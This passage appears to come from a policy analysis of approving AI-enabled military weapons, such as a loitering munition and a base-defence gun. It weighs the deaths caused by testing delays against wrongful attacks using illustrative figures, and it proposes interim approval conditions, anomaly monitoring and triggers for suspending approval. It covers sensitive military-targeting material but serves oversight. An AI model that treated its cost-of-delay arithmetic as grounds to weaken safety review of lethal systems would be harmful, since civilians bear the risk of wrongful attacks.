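Soldiers can die while a useful weapon awaits approval, and nobody investigates those deaths as a failure of the approval process. This is a serious argument for faster approval. In the war in Ukraine, drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times, though that figure does not measure how many people die because of slow approvals. Senior review is unlikely to have caused such deaths, at least before 2019, since no weapon had been through it by then.

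Critics answer that the checks exist because people in a hurry overlook problems. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The evidence for the critics is also incomplete. Tests revealed some of the Patriot's classification errors before 2003, but the crews' training did not cover them. A check that produces a warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and months spent waiting for an official to review a case do not make the weapon safer.

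A rough calculation can help show whether more testing is worth the delay. Suppose three more months of testing postpone 300 sorties of the loitering munition, each of which would have saved 0.002 soldiers' lives on average. The delay would then lead to 0.6 more soldiers' deaths on average. Suppose also that the tests might reveal a fault that makes the detector miss 53 per cent of anomalies instead of 10 per cent, and that engineers could correct it. Over the next 2,000 sorties, the correction would prevent about 8.5 wrong attacks. Even if each wrong attack killed only one person, a chance of more than about 7 per cent of finding the fault would justify the delay.

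For a gun that protects a crowded base from drones, each use might save 0.05 lives on average, and the same delay would lead to 15 deaths. Tests that could prevent at most 8.5 deaths would not justify that delay. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful. But it suggests that the memo's approach suits urgent defence much better than it suits a weapon that searches for targets among civilian traffic.

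An army can often avoid choosing between full fielding and delay by approving the weapon for a narrower set of conditions while tests continue. The interim approval then has to set limits that actually restrict how the weapon is used.

### Conditions on approval

For the munition, a first approval might contain the following conditions, with illustrative figures.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
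| Place | Open farmland with no road through it, which troops have surveyed within 24 hours |
| Weather and light | Visibility above 5 km, sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, no snow |
| Supervision | One attack at a time for each operator |
| Software | The tested version only |
| Duration | 200 sorties or six months, whichever comes first |
| Records | Images and commands from every attack, and a sample of the scenes that the detector passed |

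The limit on sorties is itself a safety measure. At 1.09 wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties, an official who approves 200 sorties accepts a 20 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. Approving 500 raises that chance to 42 per cent.

These limits belong in the official approval, because a supplier may not be able to impose them by contract. AP reports that the AI company Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

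Monitoring has to track anomalies as well as accidents. If anomalies occur on 2 per cent of sorties, reviewers should find about four in 200. Nine or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, and would be a good reason to stop and find out what has changed. But 200 sorties without a wrong attack show only that the rate of wrong attacks is below 15 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming from field records alone that the rate is below 1.09 in 1,000 would take about 2,750 sorties without a wrong attack.

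Any of the following should suspend the approval:

- a wrong attack, or an attack outside the permitted area;
- an attack that continues after an abort command that arrived in time;
- evidence that the enemy has found a reliable way to deceive the detector;
- an unapproved change to the software;
- missing records from more than a few sorties.

One wrong attack in 200 sorties would not disprove the safety case, which puts the chance of at least one at one in five. The munition should still be grounded while investigators look for the cause, because every other copy runs the same software. Two wrong attacks would be strong evidence against the safety case, because there would be only a 2 per cent chance of that if its estimate were right.

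The directive has no procedure for withdrawing an approval, so the approving officials should write one into their decision. Any commander in the field should be able to suspend use of the munition immediately, and only the officials who approved it should be able to return it to service.
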